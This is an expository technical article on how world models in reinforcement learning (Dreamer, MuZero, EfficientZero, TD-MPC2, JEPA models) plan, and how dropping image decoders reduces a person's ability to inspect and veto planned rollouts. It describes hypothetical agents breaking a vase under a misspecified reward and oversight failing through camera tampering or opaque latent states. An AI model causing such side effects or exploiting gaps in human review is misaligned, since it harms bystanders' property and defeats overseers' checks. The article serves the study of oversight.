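# Loss of inspectability in decoder-free and value-equivalent world models

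## World models, imagined rollouts and what a reviewer can read

A world model is the learned part of an AI agent that predicts what follows from an action. With a good one, an agent can test a plan in computation before acting on it. Some world models predict what a camera would show after each action, and a person can look at the predicted pictures. Others predict only the numbers the agent needs to choose an action, or vectors whose entries have no labels. These often work well too, but a person who wants to check a plan can learn much less from their predictions. Inspectability is how well a person can tell from a model's predictions what the agent predicts will happen.

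### The robot and the vase

A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. This example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early survey of how machine-learning systems could cause accidents. The robot is the agent. At every step it receives an observation (such as a camera image and readings from its joints), takes an action (a command to its motors) and receives a reward, a number that its designers have programmed. Here the reward is 1 when the box arrives and 0 at every other step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed.

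Late rewards usually count for less than early ones. The return from step $t$ is

$$R_t=\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau}\,r_{t+\tau}$$

where $r$ is the reward and the discount $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The value of a situation is the return to expect from it under a given policy. Suppose the straight route, through the vase, delivers the box 20 steps from now, and a detour delivers it 30 steps from now. With $\gamma=0.997$ the straight route is worth $0.997^{20}\approx0.942$ and the detour $0.997^{30}\approx0.914$. The straight route wins by about 0.03, and the vase never enters the calculation.

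Amodei and colleagues expect an agent with this reward to knock the vase over. The designers could add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. In a small grid-world version in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the ordinary reward-maximising agent does break the vase, although it could have reached the goal without doing so. A related puzzle in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) has a second score alongside the reward, which subtracts 5 points if the agent pushes a box against a wall and 10 if it pushes the box into a corner. That works when the designers already know what can go wrong. In a real room, the second score has to come from another source, possibly a person who looks at the plan beforehand.

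### How an agent plans with a world model

In its simplest form a world model is a function

$$(\hat{s}_{t+1},\hat{r}_{t+1})=f(s_t,a_t)$$

that takes a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and returns a predicted next state and a predicted reward. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *World Models*, add that the function has to accept its own output as input. This is what makes a rollout possible. The robot starts from its present state, applies $f$ with the action "forward", takes the predicted state, applies $f$ again with the next action, and so on for 20 steps. Only the starting point rests on a real observation. The number of imagined steps since then is the unroll depth, and an error at depth 3 becomes part of the input at depth 4.

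To choose between routes, the robot makes a rollout for each, sums the discounted predicted rewards, and adds the estimated value of the rollout's final state. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, looks again, and repeats. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the robotics literature, describes the same pattern, in which a policy proposes several action sequences, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and the system picks the most favourable.

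This is planning at decision time, which Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts with background planning, where the agent uses rollouts during training to improve its policy and then acts on the policy directly. The difference matters a great deal to a reviewer, because an agent that plans at decision time has a candidate plan before it acts, while one that planned in the background may not, and somebody then has to produce a rollout specially for the review.

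### Encoder, latent state and decoder

Images are hard to predict because even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Most world models therefore begin with an encoder, a network that turns observations into a much shorter vector called the latent state. Zidan and colleagues give the example of an early system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which compressed frames of this size to 32 numbers. A dynamics network then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, so the whole rollout consists of latent states. A decoder is a network that turns a latent state back into an image.

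Dreamer is the best-known family of agents with a decoder. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration and was the first to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch without human data. Its latent state has two parts: $h_t$, a running memory of what came before, and $z_t$, a code for the present observation. One part of the training loss is

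$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(x_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid z_t,h_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the real observation, $r_t$ the real reward and $c_t$ a flag for whether the episode continues. The first term is the reconstruction loss. It is large when the decoder assigns low probability to the real image, and its gradient runs back through the decoder into the encoder, so it pushes the latent state to carry whatever the decoder needs to draw the scene. If the vase is in the image, there is some pressure to keep the vase.

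The encoder needs a real image, so it cannot produce codes for future frames. A further term of the loss therefore trains the model to predict $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, by penalising the gap between this prediction and the code that the encoder produces from the real image. Predicted codes come to resemble encoded ones, so the decoder can turn either into an image. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images and a full list of actions, and it produced the next 45 frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot without any further images. For the robot with the box, 45 frames would cover both routes from start to finish.

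In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran Dreamer on four physical robots. They note that the decoder "enables human inspection of model predictions", but that the agent does not need it while learning behaviour. The policy trains entirely on latent states, with about 16,000 rollouts at once on a single graphics processor, and decoding them would only slow training down.

DreamerV3 also plans in the background, and it acts by sampling from its policy without lookahead. Its training rollouts are 16 steps long, with a value estimate covering everything later, so even the shorter delivery would run past the end of a rollout. To see the robot cross the room, a reviewer has to encode the current observation, run the policy and the dynamics network forward for as long as the crossing takes, and decode the predicted states. This produces a sample of what the policy would probably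 do, which the robot is not bound to follow. PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, had a decoder and planned at decision time, which is more convenient for anyone who wants to approve plans.

### What reviewing a rollout means

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give the clearest account of why a person would want the picture. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of machinery. Many of its possible action sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still judge from the predicted camera view whether the outcome is good. Likewise, in the box example, most people could not interpret twenty motor commands, but they would understand a decoded frame that shows shards on the floor.

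The reviewer's main job is to look for consequences that the reward leaves out. This is easier than writing a better reward, because the reviewer can recognise a broken vase in a picture without first listing everything that could break.

Since the world model takes actions as input, a reviewer can also enter the detour and compare its film with that of the straight route. If the vase breaks only in the film of the straight route, the breakage is avoidable, and avoiding it lowers the robot's estimated value by 0.03. The reviewer can then veto the straight route before the robot breaks the vase.

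Robotics groups have automated parts of this review. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025), a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) examines the predicted images for each plan of a robot arm in a toy kitchen. It can call for a human if no plan looks safe or suitable. *Verify2Act* (2026) replaces the reviewer with a learned critic. When told to put a red block to the left of a blue one, the system predicted the outcome of one plan, rejected it, and accepted a second. It never executed an incorrect plan, while the methods it was compared with did so in 5–7% of episodes.

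With a different world model, though, the same procedure failed to verify 38% of plans within its budget and executed them anyway. These plans succeeded slightly more often (67%) than the verified ones (59%), so a veto is about as reliable as the predictions behind it. The critic in this example also scores only whether the imagined state meets the stated goal. A plan that broke a vase would pass unless the instruction mentioned the vase, so the original problem remains.

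Speed is one difficulty with human review. Amodei and colleagues considered having a person check risky exploratory actions, but noted that there may be too many of them or they may come too fast to judge. The walking robot in *DayDreamer* issued motor commands 20 times a second. A person can review a route across a room, or the occasional plan that an automatic check has flagged, but not every command.

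The camera is another weak point. In Christiano and colleagues' story, the diamond can look safe because a thief has tampered with the camera, and a model that correctly predicts the camera view will then predict a safe-looking diamond. In the room with the vase, the box may block the camera's view even without tampering.

The predicted picture may also be wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared rolled-out latent states with the states that the encoder produced from what actually happened, on a scale where 100% is perfect agreement. On a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, DreamerV3 scored 95% after ten steps when it received the exact physical state and 64% when it received images. Across their tests, agents could earn high rewards with inaccurate rollouts. The tasks were few and deliberately simple, so the results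 don't show how common this is, but they do show that we can't infer from the robot's reliable delivery of its boxes that its pictures of the future are right.

Collisions, such as a box hitting a vase, may be especially hard for a world model to predict. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap write that earlier world models could not accurately predict object interactions in complex environments. They report that their new model, Dreamer 4, can simulate complex object interactions in real time.

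Even when a decoded rollout is accurate, a reviewer needs information that it doesn't show. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints usually sit outside the model. A decoded frame can show a broken vase without indicating that the damage matters or how certain the prediction is.

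### Three training signals

*VJEPA* (2026) contrasts reconstruction with two other ways to train a world model. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing agent, learns from rewards, values and policies without ever reconstructing an observation. Models built on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, learn to predict the latent state that their own encoder will assign to the next observation.

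| Training signal | What the loss penalises | Examples | What a person can read at each imagined step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | Decoded observations that differ from the real ones | PlaNet, Dreamer | A predicted image, usually with a predicted reward |
| Value equivalence | Errors in predicted rewards, values and policies | MuZero | A reward, a value and a probability for each action |
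| Latent self-prediction | Distance between the predicted latent state and the encoder's latent state for the next observation | JEPA models | An unlabelled vector, which software can compare with other vectors |

Many systems combine these objectives. Murphy lists EfficientZero and TD-MPC, two successors to MuZero, as adding latent self-prediction to reward and value prediction. The added objective doesn't produce images that a reviewer could inspect.

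There is a good reason to stop reconstructing the image. Murphy explains that a network of limited size that has to predict every pixel may use its capacity on the background, because the background fills most of the image and getting it right reduces the average error most. The network then predicts small moving objects less accurately, though they often matter more for control. A reconstruction loss does favor representing the vase, but if the vase covers only a few dozen pixels, a decoder can blur it away with little increase in error.

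Unroll depth also limits models without a decoder. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2.1, a JEPA model trained on video, on robot tasks that take 16 to 53 control steps. With five-step rollouts, the model ranked actions reliably only five to ten steps ahead, and planning from imagination alone rarely completed a task.

Without the picture, a reviewer of the robot with the box sees only the values that a perfectly working value-equivalent model gives the two routes, 0.942 and 0.914. Both numbers are correct, but the theory of such models allows the latent state behind them to omit the vase entirely. A self-predictive model may well have kept the vase in its latent vector, but nobody can see it there without another tool. The question is how much oversight people lose without the picture, how much of it they can recover afterwards, and whether the gains in performance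 and computation justify the loss that remains.

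## How MuZero and latent self-prediction plan without predicting observations

MuZero can compare sequences of actions without predicting the observations they would produce. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned in Go, chess and shogi using a program that contained the rules of the game, so every imagined move led to an exact position that anyone could set up on a board. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues replaced that program with a learned model in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), so that the search could work where the rules are unknown. The search itself changed little, but MuZero represents each imagined position as a vector instead of an exact board position.

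### MuZero's three networks

$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k)\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

The encoder $h$ gives the starting latent state $s^0$, and the dynamics network $g$ gives each later state and a predicted reward. The prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and returns a value $v$ and a policy prior $p$, which is a probability for each action and serves as a first guess at which actions are good. The superscript $k$ is the unroll depth.

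For Atari video games, the encoder receives the last 32 colour frames and the 32 actions that led to them, which total more than a million numbers. It compresses them to a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 numbers. The search then works only with latent states of this size.

The dynamics network is deterministic, so each action sequence leads to exactly one latent state. When the robot's box might or might not tip the vase over, the model does not represent the two outcomes as separate branches.

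### One search

MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search at every real time step. The root of the tree is $s^0$, and each branch is an action. The search runs 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in the board games, and each simulation adds one latent state to the tree.

A simulation starts at the root and moves down, choosing at each latent state $s$ the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a)=Q(s,a)+C\,\sqrt{n}\;\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}\qquad\text{with}\qquad C=1.25+\log\Big(1+\frac{n+1}{19{,}652}\Big)$$

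$N(s,a)$ counts how often earlier simulations took action $a$ from $s$, and $n$ is the sum of these counts over all actions. $Q(s,a)$ is the average return from those simulations, or 0 for an untried action. $P(s,a)$ is the policy prior. The score therefore favours actions that have had high returns so far, and adds a bonus for actions that have a high prior probability but that the search has seldom tried. The factor $C$ stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size. MuZero also rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, since rewards in some games run into the thousands.

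When the simulation takes an untried action, it calls $g$ once to get the reward and the new latent state, and $f$ once to get that state's value and policy prior. It then passes the result back up the tree. For a simulation that reaches depth $l$, the return credited to its first action is

$$G=r^1+\gamma r^2+\dots+\gamma^{\,l-1}r^l+\gamma^{\,l}v^l$$

which is the form that Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, give for it. For actions further down, the sum starts at their own reward.

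### A search by hand

Suppose the robot with the box has two long moves, "forward" and "aside". It can deliver the box in two forward moves, which take it through the vase, or in three moves by a detour. With $\gamma=0.9$, the true returns are 0.9 for the straight route and 0.81 for the detour. The numbers below are invented for a network early in training whose value estimates are still too low. The policy prior is 0.5 for each action, ties go to "forward", and rescaling is unnecessary because all returns lie between 0 and 1.

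Both scores are 0 before any visits, so simulation 1 goes forward. The dynamics network predicts a reward of 0, and the prediction network gives the new latent state a value of 0.30. The return is $0+0.9\times0.30=0.27$.

In simulation 2, "forward" scores $0.27+0.5\times\tfrac12\times1.25=0.583$ and "aside" scores $0+0.5\times1\times1.25=0.625$, so the search selects "aside". The model predicts a reward of 0 and a value of 0.25, which gives a return of 0.225.

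In simulation 3, each action has one visit, so each gets a bonus of $0.5\times\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\times1.25=0.442$. "Forward" scores higher, 0.712 to 0.667. Its latent state is already in the tree, so the simulation continues from there with a second forward move. The dynamics network predicts a reward of 1 for the delivery, and the value afterwards is 0. The return is $0+0.9\times1+0.81\times0=0.90$, and the average for "forward" rises to $(0.27+0.90)/2=0.585$.

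| Simulation | Actions | Predicted rewards | Value of the last latent state | Return for the first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | forward | 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | aside | 0 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 3 | forward, forward | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

MuZero then chooses by visit counts. The probability of an action at the root is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the choice favours the most visited action. "Forward" has two visits and "aside" has one, so with $T=1$ the robot goes forward with probability 2/3. With $T=0.25$, the setting for the last part of MuZero's Atari training, the probability is 16/17.

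### What a log of the search contains

A complete log of this search contains the action sequences, predicted rewards, values, policy priors and visit counts. It can also include the latent states, which at the size used for Atari add 9,216 numbers to each row of the table. A reviewer can work out from the log that the robot prefers to go forward because the model predicts a reward after two forward moves.

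The log has no predicted observation at any step. A reviewer can't tell from it where the robot would be after the first move, what it would touch, or what the reward of 1 is for. The vase breaks in simulation 3, but that simulation's row would look the same if the room were empty. The value estimates are even harder to interpret because each one condenses the whole future into a number. In Atari, the network outputs probabilities over 601 possible values rather than one number, but these don't show which events lead to which value.

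In chess this is a small loss, because a person can play the logged moves on a real board. Some lines may not be playable, since MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root and its search can continue past the end of the game. For the robot, replaying the actions would require an accurate simulator of the room, which could itself have been used for planning.

The log also records only what the search tried. The example does not show what would follow from "aside, forward", the start of the safe route.

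### Training on rewards, values and policies

MuZero stores the games it plays. For a training step, it draws a stretch of a stored game, encodes the observations at the beginning, and feeds the dynamics network the five actions that the agent really took next. The loss compares the predictions along this rollout with the record:

$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(y_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

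The target for the predicted reward is $u_{t+k}$, the reward the agent received at that step. The target for the value is $y_{t+k}$. In board games this is the final result, and in Atari it is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards and the value the search estimated ten steps later. The target for the policy prior is $\pi_{t+k}$, the visit distribution of the search the agent ran at that step. The last term only keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

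The search worked by hand would give a policy target of 2/3 for "forward" and 1/3 for "aside". Training on this target raises the prior for "forward" above 0.5, so the next search initially favours the straight route. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) use the term "behaviour policy" for the policy that results from search, to distinguish it from the prior. The agent uses the behaviour policy to choose its real actions, so this policy also determines which data the model learns from.

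The loss has no term for the latent state $s^k$ itself. For example, it doesn't compare $s^1$ with the real next observation $o_{t+1}$, or with $h(o_{t+1})$, the latent state that the encoder would produce from it. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the transition has no explicit target. It is trained only through the rewards, values and policies that the networks compute from the latent states. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this. They write that there is "no direct constraint or requirement" that the latent state contain enough to reconstruct the observation, and that it need not match the true state of the environment.

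Many different latent representations can therefore give the same loss. For example, one could shuffle the 9,216 entries of every latent state, rewire the three networks to match, and get exactly the same loss, so the entries have no fixed meaning that a reviewer could look up. The predicted state $s^1$ and the encoded state $h(o_{t+1})$ may also be quite different vectors, provided that both lead to the right predictions. For the same reason, a latent state can omit the vase without penalty if no future reward depends on it.

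### Latent self-prediction and the danger of collapse

Latent self-prediction gives the next latent state a target. In its simplest form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\big\lVert g(h(o_t),a_t)-h(o_{t+1})\big\rVert^2$$

where $g$ now returns only a latent state. The real next observation enters the training, but only after it has passed through the encoder. Anything that the encoder drops is missing from the prediction and the target alike, and costs nothing.

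In the extreme case, known as collapse, the encoder can discard all information about the observations. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes how this happens. If $h$ maps every observation to the same vector $c$, the dynamics network only has to output $c$, and the loss is exactly zero. The room then has the same latent state whether the vase is intact or in pieces, and so does every other room.

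A decoder prevents collapse because it can't reconstruct different images from the same constant vector. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes reconstruction in Dreamer as an implicit signal against collapse. A model without a decoder needs another way to prevent it, and several exist.

One is the stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, which treats the target as a constant during each update. Training can then reduce the loss only by moving the prediction towards the target, not by changing the encoder so that the target moves towards the prediction.

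Another is a target network, a separate copy of the encoder that follows the original slowly. If $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights and $\theta_m$ for those of the copy, each update sets

$$\theta_m\leftarrow\tau\,\theta_m+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With $\tau=0.99$ the copy moves 1% of the way at each step. The constant solution still has zero loss with either device, but both change the path of training, which in practice usually ends at a different solution. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, note that the theoretical understanding of both is limited, since in general they don't minimise a well-defined objective.

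Maes and colleagues instead add a regulariser, SIGReg, to the loss so that a constant latent state is no longer a good solution. SIGReg projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a bell curve. If every latent state is the same, the values along each direction form a single spike, so the penalty is high. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+0.1\times\text{SIGReg}$, with no stop-gradient or target network.

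### Three agents that combine self-prediction with rewards

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, added self-prediction to Rainbow, an agent that learns action values directly and doesn't plan. Their method, SPR, rolls the dynamics network out for five steps and compares each predicted latent state with the one that a target encoder gives the real observation:

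$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPR}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\hat{y}_{t+k}\cdot\tilde{y}_{t+k}}{\lVert\hat{y}_{t+k}\rVert\,\lVert\tilde{y}_{t+k}\rVert}$$

Small additional networks project the predicted state and the target into shorter vectors, $\hat{y}$ and $\tilde{y}$. Each term is the cosine of the angle between these vectors, so a perfect rollout scores −5. The full loss is Rainbow's loss plus twice this one.

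The best version of SPR also shifts the images slightly and varies their colours at random before encoding them. Schwarzer and colleagues found that with these distortions they could set $\tau=0$, which makes the target encoder an exact copy of the current one, with the gradient blocked. Results were much worse without a target encoder. They mention that an earlier model, DeepMDP, predicted the output of its own current encoder and needed a reconstruction loss to avoid collapse.

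SPR uses its rollouts only to train the encoder. When the agent acts, it computes action values from the current latent state, so there isn't even a list of considered action sequences to review.

EfficientZero, the system of Ye and colleagues, adds the same kind of loss to MuZero and keeps the search. They argue that MuZero's own targets teach the dynamics network too little when data are scarce. Rewards are single numbers and often zero, value targets are noisy because they rest on other estimates, and policy targets depend on the search. The next latent state, by contrast, has at least a few hundred entries, and every one of them is a target. Their loss is

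$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The consistency term is again a negative cosine similarity over five unrolled steps, with a stop-gradient on the encoder's side. It trains the predicted state $s^1$ to match the encoded next observation $h(o_{t+1})$, which MuZero does not do. Images decoded from predicted states were recognisable only when the model was trained with this term.

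Another change in EfficientZero makes its log slightly less informative. The network predicts the running total of rewards along the rollout instead of each reward, because Ye and colleagues noticed that in Pong it is easy to predict that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact step at which the player will lose the point. The network predicts the totals more accurately, but a reviewer can tell less precisely from them when something happens.

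TD-MPC2 applies the combination to continuous control, where an action is a vector of motor commands with up to 39 entries. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, chose to leave out the decoder because predicting raw observations over long horizons is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to better control. In the notation used for MuZero, their loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k\Big[\lVert s^{k+1}-\mathrm{sg}(h(o_{t+k+1}))\rVert^2+\mathrm{CE}(\hat{r}^k,r_{t+k})+\mathrm{CE}(\hat{q}^k,q_{t+k})\Big]$$

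where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, and $\lambda$ gives later steps less weight. The target $q_{t+k}$ is the real reward plus the discounted value of the predicted next state, according to a slowly updated copy of the value network. *Sensorimotor World Models* describes the TD-MPC family as relying on a slowly updated encoder as well. In TD-MPC2's own objective, however, the target comes from the current encoder behind a stop-gradient.

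With continuous actions a tree of separate branches isn't practical. TD-MPC2 instead samples many action sequences of length $H$ from a bell curve around its present best plan, and adds some that its policy prior proposes. It rolls each one out and scores it by

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat{r}^k+\gamma^H\hat{q}^H$$

The agent then moves the bell curve towards the highest-scoring sequences and repeats. After a fixed number of rounds, it executes the first action and plans again. Like MuZero's log, a log of this process contains candidate sequences, rewards and a final value, but it has no visit counts or named actions. For the robot with the box, a column of motor commands would replace "forward".

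### Planning towards a picture of the goal

LeWorldModel and similar JEPA models learn without any rewards, from recorded observations and actions. They need another way to tell a good plan from a bad one, so a person supplies a picture $o_g$ of the desired result. The planner encodes it and looks for the actions whose predicted final state is closest to it:

$$C(a^1,\dots,a^H)=\lVert s^H-h(o_g)\rVert^2$$

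The search resembles TD-MPC2's, except that the agent may execute several actions before it plans again. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that a model trained on internet video, plus less than 62 hours of robot video, used this approach to plan picking and placing with real robot arms in two laboratories.

The planner's score is a single number, however detailed the latent state. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the encoder represents an image as 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each, and the planner averages 327,680 squared differences into one score. A log of such a plan contains action sequences, latent vectors and distances, but no rewards or values. The goal picture is the only part of the log that a person can look at, and a person supplied it. It shows what the agent is supposed to achieve, but not what the agent expects to happen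 along the way.

A goal picture has an advantage over a reward here, because a photograph of the room with the box delivered and the vase still standing makes the vase part of the goal even if nobody thought to mention it. Whether this protects the vase depends on how much the vase contributes to the distance from the goal. Suppose the latent state has two entries, one for the position of the box and one for the vase, and the goal is $(1,\,0.01)$. The straight route, which breaks the vase, ends at $(1,\,0)$, a squared distance of 0.0001 from the goal. The detour leaves the vase standing but stops slightly short, at $(0.95,\,0.01)$, a squared distance of 0.0025. The planner chooses the straight route because it ends closer to the goal.

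A decoder could still recover the vase perfectly in this example by multiplying the second entry by 100. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) proves more generally that a decoder may be able to recover part of the state exactly even when that part contributes arbitrarily little to the distance. So a reviewer who finds the vase in the latent state can't conclude that the planner takes it into account.

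The loss doesn't correct this, because it trains the model to predict, while the planner uses the model to measure distances. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) calls this mismatch a gap between training and planning, and *Time-to-Goal* (2026) likewise looks for a cost that reflects progress towards the goal. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, argues that the usual ways of preventing collapse leave distances meaningless. An ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, so the step from an intact vase to a broken one is as long as the step back. When Hu tested whether distances could identify irreversible changes in four simulated environments, LeWorldModel scored between 0.39 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained with a directed distance, $\sum_i\max(0,\,y_i-x_i)$, scored between 0.95 and 1.00. This is promising for oversight, because a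 planner could flag irreversible steps without rendering them as images, but so far the result comes from a few small environments.

Reviewers can also learn more from the log if the actions are readable. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a simulated robot that rearranges blocks. The planner uses a JEPA model in which each imagined step is a complete skill lasting 256 control steps. In one version, an action is a label that gives the kind of skill, the object and the target, so a person can read the plan as a list of moves. In another, an action is a compressed code for the random input of the robot's policy, and the plan is as opaque as the predictions. Even the labels show only what the robot is meant to do with each block. If the model predicted that the arm would knock over a second block on the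 way, the prediction would show up only as a different vector.

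## What the theory allows such a model to leave out

A planner that chooses between routes by their value needs a model that gets the values right. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) shows that the model has to get surprisingly little else right. A small version of the robot's problem shows why.

Each whole route counts as a single action. The straight route has a reward of 0.942 and the detour 0.914, which are the discounted values of a delivery after 20 and 30 steps. The room has four states, because the robot is either at the start or has delivered the box, and the vase is either intact or broken. After the delivery the robot stays where it is and earns nothing more. A state $s$ is the real condition of the room, not a latent vector, and $\gamma$ is the discount from one decision to the next.

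### Value equivalence

The Bellman operator is the basic step in calculating values. It takes a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and returns a new function:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\;s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

The new number for a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted old number of the state that follows, averaged over the policy's possible actions and their possible outcomes. Repeatedly applying the operator to any starting $v$ leads to $v_\pi$, the policy's true value function. For the policy "always straight", starting from 0 everywhere, one application gives 0.942 in the two start states and 0 in the two delivered states, and further applications don't change these values.

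A learned model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and therefore its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Choose some policies, collected in a set $\Pi$, and some functions, collected in a set $\mathcal{V}$. For this choice, Grimm and colleagues call the model value equivalent to the environment if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

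This definition does not require predicted states to match real ones. The model may predict the wrong state for the robot, as long as every function in $\mathcal{V}$ assigns that state the same value as the correct one.

### Why the set of acceptable models shrinks

Each pair of a policy and a function is a test of the model. For example, one function is 1 in the state "delivered, broken" and 0 elsewhere. Applying the operator for "always straight" to this function at "start, intact" gives $0.942+\gamma$ in the real room, where the vase breaks, and 0.942 in a model where the vase survives. The difference reveals the model's error, but it would disappear if the function had the same value in both delivered states.

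Adding policies or functions can only remove models from the acceptable set, because each addition is another test a model must pass. The true model passes every test, so it always stays in the set. With all policies and all functions, it is the only model left, because functions like the one above, each equal to 1 in a single state, test every transition probability separately.

Grimm and colleagues also bound how much freedom remains after a given number of tests. Suppose the rewards are known and only the transitions are in question. The transition table for the room has a row for each state and action, so 8 rows of 4 probabilities, or 32 numbers. The policies "always straight" and "always detour" between them test every row, and each function then supplies one equation per row. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds nothing, because a model that passes with $v_1$ and $v_2$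 automatically passes with any weighted sum of them. For $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the number of dimensions left is at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Multiplied out, this is the number of entries in the table minus the number of equations. With 4 states, 2 actions and $m=2$, it comes to $4\times(8-4)=16$ for $k=2$, to 8 for $k=3$ and to 0 for $k=4$.

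For $k=1$ the bound is 24, which is no restriction, because each row of probabilities must sum to 1 and so has only three free numbers to begin with. The proof doesn't use this requirement, so the bound is often loose. For $k=2$ the bound is 16, but the two functions leave at most 8 free dimensions unless some weighted sum of them is constant.

### Proper value equivalence

A planner doesn't need every function. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, keep only the ones that matter in the end, the value functions of the policies themselves. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to $\Pi$ if

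$$\tilde{v}_\pi=v_\pi\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

where $\tilde{v}_\pi$ is the value of the policy according to the model.

This set can still contain more than one model even when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy. For each policy, the model has to be right only about that policy's own value function, and value functions are usually a small part of all functions. In the room, every policy has a value of 0 in both delivered states, because nothing after the delivery earns a reward. The function that exposed the false model is therefore not the value function of any policy, so adding policies will not supply the missing test. All value functions here are weighted sums of two functions, one for each start state, so $k$ stops at 2.

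With the true rewards, an acceptable model has to send the robot to a delivered state, but in each of the 8 rows it can divide the probability between "intact" and "broken" in any proportion. This leaves exactly 8 free numbers, one per row, all describing what happens to the vase.

If the model's rewards can also differ from the real ones, its dynamics can be much less realistic. A construction that Grimm and colleagues use in their proofs works with only two states. A machine alternates between A and B, earning 1 when it leaves A and 0 when it leaves B. With $\gamma=0.9$, A is worth $1/(1-0.81)\approx5.26$ and B is worth $0.9\times5.26\approx4.74$. In the false model, the machine never moves and earns 0.526 per step forever in A or 0.474 in B, which gives the same values. MuZero's loss would penalise this model because it also compares individual rewards, but correct values alone do not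 rule it out.

Even so, planning with any member of the set gives an optimal policy, provided that $\Pi$ contains all policies. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the best policy according to the model and $\pi^*$ the truly best one. The model gives both policies their true values, and it ranks $\tilde\pi$ at least as high as $\pi^*$:

$$v_{\tilde\pi}=\tilde{v}_{\tilde\pi}\;\ge\;\tilde{v}_{\pi^*}=v_{\pi^*}$$

So $\tilde\pi$ is truly optimal as well. The same argument works if $\Pi$ contains only the deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

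Grimm and colleagues trained such models on a small grid world of four connected rooms. When they followed the optimal policy in one of the models, chosen at random, the simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment forbids. The model's values were still correct because the errors in its dynamics cancel out. A plot of this rollout would show an impossible path, even though the model works well for planning.

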